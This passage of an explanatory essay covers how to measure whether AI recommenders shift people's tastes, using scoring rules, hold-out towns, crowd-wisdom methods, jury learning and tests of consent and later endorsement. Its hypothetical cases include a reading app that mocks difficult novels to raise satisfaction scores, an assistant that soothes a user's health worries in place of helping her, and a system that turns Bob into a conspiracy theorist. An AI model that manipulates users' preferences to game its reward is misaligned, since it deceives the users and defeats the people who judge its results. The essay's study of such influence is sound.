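An evaluator should then draw judges at random from that audience, including people who have stopped using the app. If 500 of 1,000 users like shaggy-dog stories and 300 of the others delete the app because of them, the share of remaining users who like the stories rises from 50% to 71% (500/700), even though nobody has changed their mind.

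### Score the whole spread of responses

The developers should next forecast how responses will vary, because a forecast that "people will like it" hides the disagreement. The evaluator needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty about that disagreement. A rule is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a proposal for governing how AI changes people's preferences, mention one of the best known, the Brier score:

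Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the predicted chance that a person will laugh, and x is 1 if the person laughs and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a share q of the audience laughs, the average score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Suppose 60% of people laugh at a story. An honest forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average, where lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.33, and a forecast that everyone will laugh scores 0.40. Counting correct guesses would give all three forecasts the same score, since each predicts that a person is more likely to laugh than not, which is right for 60% of people. Averaging the unsquared distance between p and x would be even worse, because it would reward exaggeration. The honest forecast would score 0.48 and the certain one 0.40.

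For star ratings, the evaluator can compare the forecast against each person's rating and add up the squared errors for all five possible ratings. If half the audience gives a story one star and half gives it five, a forecast of exactly that split scores 0.5. A forecast that everyone will give it three stars gets the average right but scores 2, the worst possible score.

Even a perfect forecaster can't score zero when people disagree, so scores should be compared with a baseline. Suppose 80% of people laugh at half the stories and 40% laugh at the others. Someone who knows only the overall average and forecasts 60% every time scores 0.24. Someone who knows the exact percentage for each story scores 0.20. An app that scores 0.21 has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement, though 0.21 looks barely better than 0.24.

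The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the response. An app that displays its forecasts can reduce its errors by making people easier to predict, as happened with the song forecast that confirmed itself. The developers should therefore give their forecasts to the evaluator before people respond, and keep them from users and judges. Even with secret forecasts, the app can still affect responses, because it will use its predictions to decide which stories people hear.

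### Separate foresight from influence

A hold-out group helps show what would have happened without the app. Suppose 40% of the audience enjoyed shaggy-dog stories in January, the developers forecast 60% for June, and 60% of users do enjoy them then. If 59% of a randomly chosen hold-out group also enjoy them, the developers correctly forecast a real trend. If only 41% do, the app probably produced most of the rise.

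It helps to ask developers for two forecasts, one for users and one for the hold-out group. Developers who understand their app's influence might correctly forecast 60% and 41%. That would be impressive, but it would show that they know what the app does to people, and there would have been little change to foresee in anyone else. Developers who forecast 60% for both groups would be right about users but 19 points too high for the hold-out group.

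Any measurement of an AI system's influence depends on the baseline the evaluator chooses. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare how a person's preferences develop with the system and how they would develop if the system did nothing. If the two differ, the system has influenced the person. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. The hold-out group could have no comedy app, an app that picks jokes at random, or a list chosen by a human editor. If the editor also loves shaggy-dog stories, 57% of the hold-out group might come to enjoy them, and the AI's influence would look tiny. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline that suits the setting, such as a human tutor when evaluating an AI one.

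### When the hold-out group hears the jokes anyway

The app can still influence people in a hold-out group. Their friends use it, they hear shaggy-dog stories at work, and comedians who have noticed the new fashion tell them on the radio. The evaluator can measure some of this indirect influence by introducing the app in randomly chosen towns, withholding it from some people there, and comparing those people with residents of towns where nobody has the app.

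| Group | Share who enjoy shaggy-dog stories in June |
|---|---|
| Users in towns with the app | 60% |
| Hold-out group in the same towns | 52% |
| People in towns without the app | 40% |

Comparing users with people in the other towns puts the app's effect at 20 points. A comparison with their neighbours would show only eight, because the app also raised the figure by 12 points among neighbours who never used it.

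In fashion the error can go the other way. Suppose 20% of people would wear berets without an AI stylist. With the stylist, 30% of its users wear them, and the hold-out group, who don't want to look like the users, drop to 12%. The gap between the groups is 18 points, but the stylist raised beret-wearing among its users by only 10 points.

Using whole towns reduces contact between the groups, but it also reduces how much the evaluator learns from each person. People in the same town resemble one another, partly because they influence one another. If n people live in towns that each supply m judges, they provide about as much information as

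n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unconnected people, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, here a measure of how alike people in the same town are. With 20 towns, 1,000 judges in each and a ρ of only 0.02, the 20,000 judges are worth about 950 unconnected people. Recruiting ten times as many judges in the same towns would raise this to only about 1,000. Splitting the original 20,000 among 40 towns would raise it to about 1,800. The number of separate communities therefore matters much more than the number of people, and early luck, which sent the Music Lab's worlds in different directions, is another reason to have many.

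An experimenter can create far more communities online. A website could divide visitors into parallel worlds, as the Music Lab did, and use the recommender in half of those worlds. This works well for unfamiliar songs over a few weeks, but less well for slow changes in taste, because members of different worlds still watch the same television and no experimenter can keep them apart for years.

Using separate towns doesn't provide an AI-free comparison either, because people in all of them may use chatbots and read AI-written jokes. The experiment can measure what this app adds, but not how AI as a whole has changed comedy.

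### Ask again, and ask other people

The hold-out comparison doesn't show whether people's tastes have changed or they are going along with a fashion. To find out, the evaluator could stop the recommendations for some users and test them several months later. Those users and the comparison group should hear the same new stories, without ratings or any sign of what the app predicted.

Playing the original stories again would be a poor test, because people laugh less at a joke they know. Even asking for a first opinion can affect the second. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially when their preference had been weak. They also note that people's stated preferences depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or name a price. The evaluator should ask the same question both times, and randomly assign some people to give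 their first opinion at the later date. Comparing their answers with those of people asked twice would show the effect of having been asked before.

New judges from the same audience can also help show whether the app's success depends on training its own users. If they enjoy its shaggy-dog stories too, it doesn't. If they don't enjoy them, the result is ambiguous. Regular users may have lost their sense of how long a joke should be, or they may have learned to notice things that newcomers miss. Newcomers to opera also tend to enjoy it less than regulars do. The evaluator could give the new judges a few weeks with varied examples, chosen by someone with no stake in the app, and then ask them again.

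Judges should also rate some older jokes that the app did not influence. Suppose that between January and December the average rating for these jokes falls from 3.2 to 2.8 in towns with the app, and from 3.2 to 3.1 elsewhere, while ratings for new shaggy-dog stories rise from 2.9 to 3.4 in towns with the app, and from 2.9 to 3.0 elsewhere. The app would seem to have raised ratings for shaggy-dog stories by about 0.4 and lowered them for older jokes by about 0.3. Developers who looked only at the first figure could report that users were enjoying comedy more. The evaluator has to collect the January ratings in January, because nobody can recover them later.

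### Answers that are more popular than people expect

All these tests rely on people's answers, but people may misreport their tastes or lack information that a minority has. The psychologist Dražen Prelec's methods address both problems by asking each person what they think and what they expect other people to say.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the second answer to improve on majority voting. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they could see why others would make the mistake.

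Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "No" then gets 40% of the votes instead of the expected 25%, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer, and in this example it is correct. Prelec and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer always gives the best answer that the available evidence supports. Across 490 questions on subjects from geography to skin lesions, this rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

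For some of the questions, art professionals and laypeople estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The professionals were reluctant to call an unfamiliar work expensive, because few works are. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, and the panel's majority vote had only a 10% chance. Under the surprisingly popular rule, only about 25% of the votes were enough to class a work as expensive, which corrected much of this bias.

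The right answer in that experiment was a market price, but Prelec and colleagues also suggest using the rule for panel decisions about artistic merit, where it is much harder to justify. Suppose 40% of people laugh at a shaggy-dog story, and the average prediction was that 25% would. "Funny" is then the surprisingly popular answer. But the minority in the Philadelphia example knew about Harrisburg, whereas the people who laughed may know nothing that the others don't. The result shows that people underestimated how many others would laugh, and 60% of them still didn't laugh. The rule could help if the minority had noticed something relevant, such as that the story was a clever parody of a famous one.

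The related Bayesian truth serum aims to make honesty pay. It scores an answer by

ln(actual share who gave it / predicted share)

and also rewards accurate predictions of what others will say. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and "yes" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The method relies on people treating their own taste as evidence about other people's. Someone who loves red wine will typically think red wine is more popular than the average person thinks it is, and so will expect "red" to beat the average prediction. The best strategy is then to answer truthfully.

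*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of the items. People who claimed to recognise invented items lost many points, and paying people according to their scores encouraged honesty. An evaluator has no similar way to check whether someone really enjoys opera.

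The theory also relies on assumptions that rarely hold in cultural markets. According to *Collective Revelation*, results of this type assume that people's opinions arise independently and that everyone knows how likely each opinion is. Friends who share jokes don't form their opinions independently, and a fan of one kind of comedy may not know how common other tastes are. An app that displays the number of likes can also remove the incentive to be honest. If everyone knows that 60% of people like a story, the predicted and actual shares are the same, so every answer scores ln(1), which is zero.

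Users' honest reports of what they like don't show where the taste came from. A user who learned to love shaggy-dog stories from an app will truthfully report loving them.

### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a system decide whose judgements count when people disagree. The system learns to predict how each individual in a dataset would rate something new. The user then specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

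The composition of a jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 80% of comedians and 30% of students would book a certain act for a festival. A jury of six comedians and six students would be expected to favour the act with 55% of the vote, while a jury of three comedians and nine students would be expected to reject it, with only 42.5% in favour. If a system reported only the combined vote, the festival would not know that the result depended on how many of the jurors were students.

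Gordon and colleagues tested the method on offensive online comments, which people had rated from 0 to 4. An ordinary model's predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Adding each rater's demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and also training on the rater's own past ratings reduced it to 0.61. This suggests that jury seats defined by groups such as "women" or "people over 60" would leave out much of what makes tastes differ. When 16 content moderators designed juries, their choices changed about 14% of the system's decisions, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual.

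Gordon and colleagues hope that designers will one day assemble juries from different artistic schools, but taste raises difficulties that offensive comments do not. Many of the moderators gave extra seats to groups whom the comments attacked, since those groups had relevant experience and the most to lose. It is less obvious who should get extra seats to judge a coat. A developer could also keep rearranging the seats until the jury approved of the product. The system includes a tool that finds the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which was meant to make decisions easier to understand but would help a developer who wanted a particular answer. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the jury in advance, along with the audience and the date.

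The jurors are also predictions based on old ratings. They don't discuss a work, tire of a style or learn to like it, so a jury modelled on January's ratings will keep reflecting January's tastes. That makes it a poor guide to what people will wear next year, but it may be useful for measuring change. If the model still predicts in June that people will dislike shaggy-dog stories, and the same people now enjoy them, either their tastes have changed or the model was wrong in January. Comparing its predictions with new ratings from people in towns without the app would help to show which.

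### When changing taste is a success

An experiment can show that an app taught people to enjoy shaggy-dog stories, but not whether it should have. A rule against changing people's tastes would prevent developers from offering even a music course. Painters change how people see other paintings, and nobody objects. Schools deliberately try to change what pupils enjoy. Kanwal and Tran point out that Aristotle wanted moral education to shape people's desires through habit, and that modern institutions deliberately encourage values such as tolerance.

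One difference between a painter and an app that quietly adjusts what people see is that the painter works openly. Visitors to an exhibition know that somebody is trying to show them something, and they can leave. Disclosure makes influence easier to resist, but it doesn't make it harmless. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, agree with philosophers who think that people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works.

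**Consent** is a stricter test. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict how an item would change a user's preferences could ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This works for a person who signs up for a month of opera, but it works poorly when people discover a new taste by surprise. Few of the people who first heard hip-hop in the Bronx had asked for their taste in music to change. People may also agree to a change without understanding what it will be like to have the new taste. And consent from users doesn't cover their neighbours, whose tastes moved by 12 points in the example of the towns.

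**Endorsement afterwards** avoids the need to predict. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions for acceptable influence is that the person, looking back, would not reject what happened. If a former opera sceptic is glad to have taken the course, that is good evidence that it was worthwhile. But a system that changes someone's taste can also produce their endorsement of the change.

Suppose a reader who loves difficult novels asks an app to help find time for more of them. The developers have trained the app to maximise how satisfied users say they are at the end of the year. It learns that thrillers please people more easily, so it recommends difficult novels less and less often and adds reviews that mock them as pretentious. In December the reader gives the app nine out of ten, now believing that the love of difficult novels was a pretence and relieved to have dropped it. Another app, which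 found good difficult novels and helped the reader persist with them, might have got seven. The first app scores higher, although in January the reader would have been horrified by this change in taste.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health will satisfy her more than encouraging her to eat well. In the end she truly feels satisfied and endorses what the assistant did.

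They illustrate the conflict with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. By his original preferences, each conspiracy story the system shows him is worth −100, but the first one converts him, and he then values each at +100. Three stories in a row are therefore worth −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones. If each story is scored by how he feels about it at the time, the total is +100 (−100 for the first and +100 for each of the other two), so a system that maximised this total would also convert him.

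Always following his original preferences isn't safe either. A system that did so would keep giving Ovid to Hume's reader, who prefers Ovid at twenty but Tacitus at fifty. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would keep pushing him to write poetry even after he had become a poet and hated it.

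They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either permitted influence that seemed wrong or was too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows the system to act only if the person would be at least as well off as with no system, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have:

value of acting ≥ value of doing nothing, for every possible set of preferences

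Suppose the opera sceptic values the course at −2 now, would value it at +8 after taking it, and would value doing nothing at 0 in either case. The rule forbids the course because the sceptic currently values it less than doing nothing, even though the sceptic would later thank the teacher for it. The rule would have protected Bob for the same reason.

**Meta-preferences**, wishes about one's own wishes, can separate these cases. Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on so much cooking. A recommender that changed this taste would be doing that person a favour. Other people have guilty pleasures, which they wish they didn't enjoy. Ashton and Franklin object that the penalty on induced shifts can't distinguish these cases.

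An evaluator could ask people about their meta-preferences at the start and keep the answers. The opera student might say "I'd like to enjoy this", and the reader of difficult novels would certainly not have said "I'd like to stop". But nobody in 1970 could have wished to like hip-hop, so a change in taste isn't always bad just because nobody wished for it beforehand. Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they warn that a recommender could change those too. The app that mocked difficult novels did this, because by December the reader no longer wanted to like them. Comparing the reader's answers from January and December would reveal the change, but it couldn't prove that the earlier wishes were wiser.

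Kanwal and Tran propose that when a system is unsure what someone really wants, it should **keep alternatives available** by preserving that person's ability to choose differently later. Testing for this doesn't require anyone to decide which version of the person is right. The thriller app fails if difficult novels vanish from its recommendations. It may fail even if they stay in the catalogue, because Kanwal and Tran also care whether people can still change their minds, and a reader who has lost the patience for long sentences has fewer real options than the catalogue lists.

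The evaluator could test this by giving the reader two good difficult novels, a free month and a record of what the app had recommended, and then asking again. If the reader still prefers thrillers, the preference deserves more weight than the December survey gave it. The test can be too strict. Learning to appreciate good coffee may permanently spoil instant coffee, but few coffee drinkers would call that a loss of freedom. The test is more convincing when applied to a whole audience. If an app makes shaggy-dog stories popular but other comedians can still find work, people who dislike those stories can watch the other comedians instead.

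Kanwal and Tran add three other conditions. A system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against their deeper values, change preferences too far or too fast, or make people's factual beliefs less accurate. The last is the easiest to apply to taste. A shop that falsely tells customers that everyone is buying a coat has misled them, whatever they later think of the coat. For the other two, someone has to decide how much conflict or change is too much, and Kanwal and Tran don't set those limits.

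No single test gives the right answer in every case, but the tests fail in different ways. The opera course passes most of them, but the thriller app passes only the test of whether users endorse the change afterwards, which is also the easiest for a developer to measure.

### Rules that developers publish

Developers could include limits on influence in the public documents that describe how their models should behave. One such document is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced that anyone could freely use and adapt the version OpenAI released with it, so another company could add its own rules about taste.

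OpenAI has also measured how consistently its models follow the document, and found overall rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These rates combine many kinds of behaviour, so they don't measure how well a model writes jokes or handles differences in taste.

Checking answers one at a time would also miss a gradual change. A user could receive 200 recommendations for shaggy-dog stories, each honest, harmless and exactly what they asked for, and still end up with a different sense of humour. Some standards may be impossible to write down. Leibo and colleagues describe implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people follow and enforce without being able to state them precisely. How hard a friend may push a favourite band is probably another such norm. A developer could make a more definite promise, such as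 not to move users' tastes by more than a set amount in a year, but could check it only by comparing its users with people the system had not reached.
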